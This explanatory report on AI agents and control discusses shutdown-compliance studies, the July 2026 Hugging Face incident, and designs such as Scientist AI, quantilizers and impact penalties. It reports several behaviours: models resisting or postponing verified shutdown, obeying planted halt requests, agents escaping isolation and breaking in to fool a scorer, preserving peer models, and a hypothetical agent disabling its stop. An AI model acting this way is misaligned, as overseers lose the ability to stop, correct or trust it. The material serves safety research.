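Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, although it failed only 0.9% of the time on SWE-bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed at most 0.3% of the time on each benchmark.

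The rates were much higher in an earlier, smaller set of runs, where the request arrived as plain text and the model had no way to check it. Biyani and colleagues also tested the opposite mistake, stopping when nobody with authority had asked. They hid false requests for an emergency halt in files and query results that a model read during its task. The table gives their results for Terminal-Bench.

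| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | False requests obeyed, out of 32 (no check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

Gemini nearly always obeyed real requests to stop, but it also obeyed most of the false ones. Qwen obeyed no false requests but ignored almost half of the real ones. DeepSeek balanced the two reasonably well, though 32 false requests are too few to rank the models closely. If an agent can't tell who is speaking, making it easier to stop also makes it easier to sabotage. Much of this behavior seems to reflect uncertainty about who has authority, which developers can reduce by providing a signature check.

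Checking whether a request is genuine does not solve the whole problem, because some models confirmed that it was and still didn't stop. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Applying these shares to the overall failure rates gives roughly 300 cases in 63,000 tests, or about one in 200. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair.

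Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that models gave for not stopping. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failures involved suspicion of the request. Most of these came from Qwen, and few of the suspicious replies used the signature check. Models put the task first in 12% of the failures on SWE-bench, 22% on Terminal-Bench and 26% on SWE-chat. Other failures came from confusion, such as the 19% on SWE-chat in which the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. When Kimi was ordered to stop because it had nearly used up its token budget, it took this as a reason to work faster.

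The paper does not name a wish to survive among the models' stated reasons. But those may not be the real reasons, and the models gave none for about half of the failures on SWE-bench. The timing of the SWE-bench failures gives some support to devotion to the task as an explanation. The failure rate rose from 0.3% at the start of the recorded work to 1.2% at the end, partly because more models said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, however, failures peaked in the middle.

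The low rates could be misleading if models recognise a test and behave better than usual. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but only 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to their average of 0.81 for transcripts of real use. It is therefore harder to attribute the SWE-chat results to models behaving better because they recognised a test.

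A more important gap is that these tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing tasks somebody had given them, so the results don't show what an agent would do to pursue a harmful goal it acquired in training.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking ability. Unlike the blackmail study, the test was not meant to find out whether agents would misbehave. OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine records of what the agents did and wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

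OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The attackers seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal the answers. Many agents were also interested in altering the records of their own work. In every explanation of this interest that the investigators saw, the agents aimed to trick the scorer, not a human.

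This is instrumental reasoning in Bostrom's and Omohundro's sense. The agents sought access and information because these would help them get a score, and agents with different tasks adopted the same intermediate aims. The convergence is narrower than in Bostrom's thesis, because all the agents expected the same kind of scorer to judge them. It is also unclear whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because METR did not investigate this.

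Some agents risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments to get information for the group, and several of them crashed or ended their own runs as a result. This behaviour doesn't fit a wish to survive, and simple devotion to their own tasks doesn't explain it either. METR attributes participation in the attack partly to a belief that the research on cheating would be widely useful, and partly to a general inclination to help "peers".

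Models may also act to benefit one another. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers speculated that the cause could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". If such motives are real, an agent might accept its own shutdown but resist another agent's.

Confusion explains only part of what happened at Hugging Face. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer made the check they were trying to evade. But they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them. Repairing the impossible tasks would have removed one reason to cheat, but developers would also have to change the agents' willingness to cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. METR's investigation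 did not cover how that willingness arose in training.

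## Can a system be generally capable without pursuing goals?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score. A system without goals would have no reason to break in, preserve itself or acquire resources. Some researchers therefore propose building AI that knows a great deal about many subjects but pursues no goals, so that developers wouldn't have to remove each dangerous disposition separately.

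### From oracles to services

An oracle is an AI that people confine to answering questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how to keep one confined. An oracle may still be an agent with goals, and it could use its answers to manipulate whoever reads them. In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building tools instead. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it. The driver can ignore the route, and the software does nothing to change the driver's mind.

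*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended this idea to an economy of AI systems, which Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third check the designs. Each has a bounded task and delivers a result. The collection is general because some services develop new ones for tasks that no existing service can do. Drexler accepted that people could build agents, and that some services might act as agents within limits, but he denied that superhuman work requires a single, long-lived, general agent.

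His proposal separates generality from the pursuit of goals, but it is weakest where services have to work together. A person or another service has to decide which circuit to design, notice that a supplier has failed, and change the plan. If people do this, the work goes only as fast as they can manage it, but a service that does it for months at a time starts to resemble the agent it was supposed to replace. Developers have also taken a different course since 2019, training a few general models and using each for almost everything.

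### How Scientist AI would work

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, leads the most detailed current attempt to build a general system without goals. He and twelve colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of a generalist agent. Their Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible but have no goals, and it would have very few affordances because it could only output probabilities.

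Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give double weight to one of its categories. A language model that has learned only to predict text isn't goal-directed either. However, it predicts what people would write, and people lie, scheme and want to survive. Developers then usually train it further on human approval, which adds goals.

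Scientist AI has two parts. The world model generates theories, expressed as statements about causes and effects, that could explain a set of observations. The inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true, taking all the theories into account. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and implies that a new drug has a 90% chance of helping a patient, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. The inference machine should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A system that adopted only the leading theory would answer 0.9, which is overconfident.

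There are far too many possible theories to do this exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. Each question has only one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the system cannot choose an answer for the effects it would have. With more computing power, the network should get closer to that probability. Bengio therefore expects Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, unlike agents, which he expects to become more dangerous.

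Most of the evidence would still be human writing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how the system could learn from this writing without imitating it. Before training, they would convert a manufacturer's claim that its drug works, for example, into a record that the manufacturer made this claim on a certain date. That the drug works is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability.

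Suppose the system initially gives the drug a 50% chance of working, and the manufacturer would make the claim for 95% of drugs that work and 80% of drugs that don't. The claim then raises the probability to only about 54%. If a trial would succeed 80% of the time for a working drug and 10% of the time for a useless one, a success raises the probability to about 90%. A model that imitated the manufacturer would learn to praise the drug. Similarly, when somebody writes that they are afraid of dying, Scientist AI should treat this as a fact about the writer that needs explaining, whereas an imitator might learn to express the same fear.

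Training must not introduce goals either. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version because of what happened after people used its answers. They call this consequence invariance. It rules out some ordinary business practices, such as keeping the version whose answers users liked best.

### Guarding an agent

Since companies will probably build agents anyway, Bengio also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail. When an agent suggests an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of some specified harm with and without the action, and a separate program blocks the action if the difference is too large. Bengio and colleagues measure this difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

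Suppose the office agent wants to disable its automatic stop, and the predictor estimates that this would raise the chance of serious damage from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds rise from −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3, so a program with a threshold of 1 blocks the action. An action that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.11% adds only about 0.1 and goes ahead. But if the effects of thirty such actions add up, the chance rises to about 1.7%. Bengio and colleagues accept that a limit on each action doesn't make a whole run safe, and that developers would have to check the whole run separately.

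Someone also has to define harm for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail. That is reasonable while the predictor only answers questions, since it is not searching for ways around the definition. But an agent that searches hard for actions the guardrail will allow puts the definition under this kind of pressure.

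The guardrail would also be expensive. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A company might therefore have to train and run a second system on the scale of its best agent.

### How strong is the safety case?

Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into groups according to how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous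 predictor is then at most

C × R

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

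Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Independence is hard to believe in this case, because a predictor that is wrong about what makes people vulnerable could misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for the same reason. The share of predictors with that misconception might be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers agree that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other things the predictor has learned, and training penalises inconsistency.

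Like the theorems on power-seeking, this argument relies on counting possibilities, and its conclusion depends on which of them training favours. It does at least include the effect of training as an explicit term, C, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

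A predictor might also conceal information it has learned. To make concealment harder, the design includes an Explainer, which generates intermediate statements such as the steps of an argument. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and people can inspect the results. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the network's internal beliefs might be impossible to put into words, and so would not appear in an explanation. The safety case also does not cover misuse, errors caused by too little data, or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor.

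All of this is still theory. Bengio launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the system. In late November 2026, its research page listed papers about the design but no trained Scientist AI or results from one. Earlier that month, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as something researchers were building. LawZero may have prototypes it hasn't published.

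The page lists one experiment, on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn from examples to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. A model might therefore be able to detect when it is being trained, which matters for any method that relies on good behaviour during training. But the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI would work.

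LawZero's first guardrail may also have weaker protection than the full design. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model first and train a system from scratch later. The safety case assumes training from scratch, so it does not cover an adapted model, which has already learned to imitate people.

### Would agents do better?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will lose to agents, partly because agents are faster. A trading program that waits for a person to approve every trade will lose to one that doesn't. He also argued that agents become more intelligent because they can learn more from the same computing power by choosing which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. Reinforcement learning can improve all these choices. If Gwern is right, agents will eventually be better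 even at answering questions.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor doesn't have to gather information itself, because ordinary code can do so using the predictor's answers. Suppose two theories are equally probable. Experiment A would succeed 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. Experiment B would succeed 60% of the time if the first is true and 50% if the second is. The uncertainty about which theory is true is 1 bit, and on average A removes 0.53 bits of it while B removes less than 0.01. A program can calculate this from the predictor's estimates and order experiment A, following a rule that anyone can read.

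This shows that a system can explore without a learned goal, but not that it will explore as well as an agent. An agent trained on thousands of investigations may learn good habits that no programmer would think to write down. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to choose tools, but only if its training rewards better predictions and ignores effects on the world. They say their safety argument would not apply if the predictor itself were trained on feedback from its own actions. These conditions exclude much of the reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve agents.

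LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if true, the claim covers only the predictor, which might be honest and accurate but much less useful than an agent. To measure how much performance the safer design sacrifices, researchers would have to compare a complete system built around Scientist AI with the best agents on the same tasks, but nobody has built such a system yet. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that most leading laboratories are still pursuing autonomous agents, under pressure for quick returns.

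### When the best answer is an agent

A system with no goals could still give somebody instructions for building an agent. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a very capable text predictor that has no goals and no memory between answers. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. Its first answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a short program that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

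This program is a simple agent, but the model didn't need the goal of creating an agent to write it. It had learned to give good answers, and an agent is a good answer to many requests. If the user ran the program, it might crash or place annoying orders. In the essay's worst case, copies of the model improve the program, share their results through a database and spread across other computers. The collection then pursues paperclips far more effectively than the original model could.

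In the essay, however, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The predictor doesn't try to change the user's mind, as an agent that wanted paperclips would. This is an advantage, but it protects only cautious people. The program is a crude version of the scaffolds that developers now routinely put around language models and deliberately run.

Scientist AI wouldn't write the program, because it only estimates probabilities. A determined user could get round this by submitting thousands of candidate programs and running the one with the best estimated chance of success. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes Scientist AI, warns that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. The paper proposes having the guardrail withhold dangerous answers.

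The guardrail would then need to be extremely accurate, because a search for the most promising plan tends to find any dangerous plans that the guardrail wrongly passes, whether an agent or a person with a list of questions does the searching. If Bensinger is right that most successful plans for very hard tasks are dangerous, removing the predictor's goals doesn't make those plans safer.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

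Publishing a prediction can change the outcome, so more than one prediction can be accurate. Suppose depositors trust an AI's forecasts about their bank. If it forecasts a 5% chance of failure, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it forecasts 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%.

Now suppose the developers train the system on the results of its published forecasts, using the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome as its error. When a forecast of q is correct, its average error is q(1 − q). This is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, so training favours the forecast that ruins the bank. Although the developers score only accuracy, they are also rewarding the system for making the world easier to predict.

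Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. The predictor learns only from data that already exists, so ruining a bank can't improve its score. It can still learn how depositors react to a forecast, because the design treats publishing one as an action with effects. A separate program looks for forecasts that would remain correct after publication. Here it finds two, that the bank will fail and that it will survive, and it can follow a written rule such as choosing the less harmful one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests asking what would happen in a world where the AI doesn't exist. This keeps the AI's influence out of the calculation, but the answer may be wrong once people read it.

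The developers must also follow the rule from one version to the next. They may add what happened to the bank to a later predictor's data, as one more fact to explain. But if they keep whichever version predicted most accurately while in use, they will again be selecting for predictors that ruin banks.

Bengio and colleagues use a simple example to show what their formal condition does and doesn't rule out. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and any probability between 25% and 75% that a predictor publishes for a step to the right becomes the true probability. The predictor could steer the marker towards position +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of that point and 25% whenever it is to the right, and its forecasts would always be accurate. The condition rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat mirror-image outcomes alike, so any pull towards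 +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. But it doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not worked out.

### Work that takes many steps

A predictor can inform each step of a long task, but somebody else has to act, look at the result and act again, perhaps hundreds of times.

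| Work | What a non-agentic predictor can supply | What people or other software must do |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a research question | The probability of each possible answer, with reasons | Decide what to ask |
| Running a series of experiments | Estimates of which experiment would be most informative | Carry out the experiments |
| Supervising an agent | The chance that each action causes a specified harm | Define the harm and set the limit |
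| Repairing software for several hours | The chance that a proposed change will work | Make the changes, run the tests and try again |
| Managing a project for months | Forecasts for rival plans | Set priorities, negotiate and deal with surprises |

For the first two kinds of work, a good predictor could do much of what people now want an agent to do. For the last two, a person could take each action on the predictor's advice, but this quickly becomes impractical as tasks get longer. A 300-step repair that needs a minute of attention per step would take the person five hours, so they may as well do it without the predictor.

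The alternative is to let a program choose the actions. A program that always picks the plan the predictor rates most likely to succeed will disable the automatic stop to finish its report, as the office agent did, even though the predictor is honest and has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its predictor is not, and they leave the safety of such systems to later work.

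Developers would still be better off than with an ordinary agent. They could read the goal in the program and change it, and they could ask the predictor whether a plan would disable the stop. A predictor that worked as intended would have no reason to lie about this, though an agent trying to finish the report might. But they would have to think of the question first, or include disabling the stop in their definition of harm.

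## Can an agent pursue its goals less hard or less far ahead?

The office agent disables its automatic stop because this makes it more likely to finish the report. Designers have looked for ways to make an agent give up such gains while still working to finish the report. The agent could accept any plan that is good enough, choose mainly among actions that people already take, be penalized for changing what it is able to do, or be trained by a method that ignores distant rewards.

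### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims for an acceptable level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) stresses that a person's behaviour changes once they reach the acceptable level, which makes satisficing more than a low-effort approximation to optimising. A satisficing agent accepts any option whose expected utility meets a threshold.

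With a threshold of 0.75, the office agent may start work and leave the stop alone (worth 0.8), disable the stop (0.95), or write and launch a second program that tries everything it can to get the report finished (perhaps 0.97). The threshold therefore allows the agent to build a maximiser. If the agent also wants to save effort, it may even prefer to do so, because it can then stop thinking about the report.

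The office agent behaved safely in the earlier example because it considered its options from most to least ordinary. The threshold only determined when it stopped looking. If it picked at random among the three acceptable options, it would leave the stop alone one time in three. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers agents that choose at random, so an agent doesn't escape it just by giving up on the best outcome.

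The threshold also has to be low enough for a safe plan to meet it. If the designer raises it to 0.9, the office agent can no longer accept the safe plan and has to disable the stop or do something worse. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* reports a related problem in a simple model of repeated choice, where the agent keeps exploring if the acceptable level is too high. A designer who doesn't know what safe plans can achieve may therefore set a threshold that leads the agent to look for unsafe ones.

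A designer could instead give the agent a target to hit on average, an approach that *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) studies. If the office agent should finish exactly 80% of its reports, disabling the stop would make it overshoot. But the agent could still hit the target by disabling the stop and then deliberately abandoning about 16% of its reports, because the target limits only how much the agent achieves, not how it does so.

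Researchers have applied satisficing to language models, but only to single replies, not to agents. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that makes replies as helpful as possible while keeping a harmlessness score above a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged over 90% of the replies that scored at least −12 (on a scale from −36 to 0) to be harmless. On one set of prompts, the method beat an earlier one by 22.3% on a measure of helpfulness. The method maximises performance on the task and requires only enough safety, which is the reverse of what the office agent needs. An agent built this way would have the same weakness as one that searches hard behind an imperfect safety filter.

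### Choosing among trusted actions

A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizing as an answer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

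A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how often a competent person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what the person might do.

This procedure limits harm even if nobody can define the harm in advance. Call the trusted probability of an action P(x) and the quantilizer's probability Q(x). The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so the agent divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. The other actions get a probability of 0. No action's probability can therefore exceed P(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

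Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x)h(x)

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that amount.

Suppose a disaster counts as a harm of 1, and the trusted distribution has an expected harm of one in a million per choice. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single choice, but over 10,000 choices the bound rises to one expected disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63%, compared with about 1% for somebody who follows the trusted distribution.

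These worst-case figures apply only if all the harmful actions are among the top 1%. If harmful actions were no better at achieving the goal than harmless ones, the quantilizer would be exactly as safe as the trusted distribution. But Bensinger argues that on hard tasks the dangerous plans are the ones that succeed, which would concentrate the harm among the top-ranked actions.

The total for 10,000 choices also assumes that every choice starts from an equally safe situation, and an agent that quantilizes one step at a time can break this assumption. For example, a dangerous plan might have three steps, each of which a person in that situation would take 1% of the time. The person would complete the plan once in a million attempts. If each step is also the most useful one available, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always takes it and so always completes the plan. A quantilizer with the same q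 that chose among whole plans would complete it at most once in 10,000 attempts. However, its designers would need a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to obtain for a month-long project.

The limit on harm also limits usefulness, because Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q applies to every action, good or bad. If a competent person would think of a brilliant experiment once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000. It can reliably match the best of what people already do, but it will rarely find something that people almost never would. A smaller q makes such discoveries more likely but weakens the bound on harm by the same factor.

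*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, whereas optimising as hard as possible may mean selecting only from bad apples. The paper then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but they include people's mistakes and crimes, and they show what people did with human abilities. An action that is harmless when one person takes it once may be harmful when thousands of copies of an agent take it at the same time.

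Choosing q is hard for a similar reason. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a quantilising agent whose designer has to set the threshold, and leaves open when an agent could adapt it for itself. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. It argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. If that is right, developers would have to choose q cautiously and accept a loss of performance without being able to justify its exact size.

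Best-of-N sampling, which is already common in language models, is closely related to quantilizing. A model writes N replies, and a second model scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. A reply can be picked only if the first model writes it, and the chance that it appears among N replies is at most N times its ordinary probability. Best-of-100 sampling therefore obeys the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the method is open to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want) when the scores are accurate only for typical replies. It proposes lowering the scores of replies that the scoring model is uncertain about. This makes an unusual reply less likely to be picked because of a scoring error, but it also penalizes unusual replies that are good.

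### Charging for side effects

Whereas satisficing and quantilizing change how the agent chooses, an impact penalty changes its goals by subtracting from its reward when it changes the world too much. The designer has to define what counts as change without listing everything that matters. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

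The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each function i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could get if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

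Suppose the office agent has two auxiliary goals, sorting files and freeing memory, and could achieve 5 units of each after doing nothing. Disabling the stop would let it run longer and achieve 6.5 of each. The total change is 3, which is 0.3 when divided by the original total of 10. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.20. Disabling the stop is now worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If starting work barely affects the auxiliary goals, leaving the stop alone is worth 0.8, so the agent leaves it alone.

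The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty, because staying on increases what it can achieve. But like the fixed penalty for tampering with an off switch, this penalty can still be too small to deter the agent when the task is worth more.

The designer must also choose a baseline to compare each action with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so under this baseline the robot has a reason to break it after collecting the reward. They avoid both problems by comparing each action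 with doing nothing at that moment.

This third baseline has trouble with delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be shut off for good unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Doing nothing at the first step hardly reduces its ability to stay on, because it can still disable the switch at the second. In an example from Turner and colleagues, disabling the switch early incurs a penalty of 1, whereas comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount factor they used. They address this by having the agent predict what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps, which requires a good model of the world.

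They tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In the others, it could bump into a person, disable an off switch, break a vase it had rescued, or stop a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent received a reward of 1 for doing its task. When the experimenters measured its performance, they subtracted 2 for the side effect, but they did not include this penalty in the agent's reward.

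Agents given random auxiliary rewards generally earned the main reward while avoiding side effects that nobody had specified. In the crate room, as few as five random reward functions were enough. The version that learned by trial and error without a model of the world failed the off-switch task because of the delay problem. With λ above 1, agents never finished the task in rooms where reaching the goal ended the run, because ending the run would have removed their ability to pursue anything else.

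These results from 2019 support the idea that many goals depend on the same things, at least in a small room. They don't show that the idea holds in a world with people in it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the method protects the agent's own options. For example, an agent could ruin somebody's reputation without much affecting its own ability to sort files or free memory.

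### Penalties on language-model agents

Language-model agents take too many kinds of action for anyone to calculate exactly what they could achieve after each one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by testing for them, for example with simulated tools so that risky actions do no harm. Some systems instead check each action before it happens. *POLAR* (2026) describes one that scores each tool call by how fully a later action could undo it. Calls that another call can reverse score highest, and those that can only be compensated for score lower. Calls that use something up irreversibly or have effects outside the system score zero. Like earlier work, this approach considers whether changes are irreversible, but it doesn't use auxiliary goals.

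*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is λ times the sum of how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for a cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting this penalty.

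Overman and Bayati also let λ change during use. It rises after each step in which the agent commits a violation and falls after each step in which it doesn't. If the target is a 10% rate of violations and the step size for adjusting λ is 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in ten is a violation. They prove that the long-run rate will not exceed the target, provided that the baseline action is always safe, the overseers' scores distinguish it from every alternative, and somebody observes each violation.

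They tried this on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Five copies of a smaller model oversaw the agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without the penalty, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a 10% target, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49.0; with a 15% target, they were 12.7% and 55.5. Each setting had only ten runs and the rewards varied widely, so these small differences in reward could be due to chance. A strict target of 5% reduced the reward to 39.5, and always taking the most cautious action reduced it to 35.0.

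The loss was larger in a test on 300 real software bugs. An agent wrote three repairs of varying thoroughness for each bug, and half the time the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers then scored the repairs after seeing only a few of the project's files. Always choosing the most thorough repair fixed 29.0% of the bugs but let through a hidden flaw in 55.0% of cases. With a 5% target, that rate fell to 5.0%, but only 14.3% of the bugs got fixed, compared with 12.0% when always choosing the least thorough repair.

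The agent therefore lost about half its performance, and most of what it had gained from thorough work. When overseers can't easily tell harmful repairs from harmless ones, only a large penalty stops the harmful ones, and it stops many good ones too. The result may exaggerate the performance loss for ordinary agents, because the experimenters placed all the flaws in the most thorough repairs. The experiment also tests whether a penalty can stop sabotage that somebody ordered, rather than harm an agent does because it helps with its task. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is a poor way to prevent very rare catastrophes, since a system has to survive its violations to learn from them.

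### Rewarding one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so an agent can learn a long plan without anyone understanding why it works. Shortening the agent's horizon removes this credit, but an agent that cares only about the next hour also won't prepare for tomorrow.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get round this by having an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. After each step, the agent gets its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually happens next. Training then increases the agent's reward for that step alone:

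Ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

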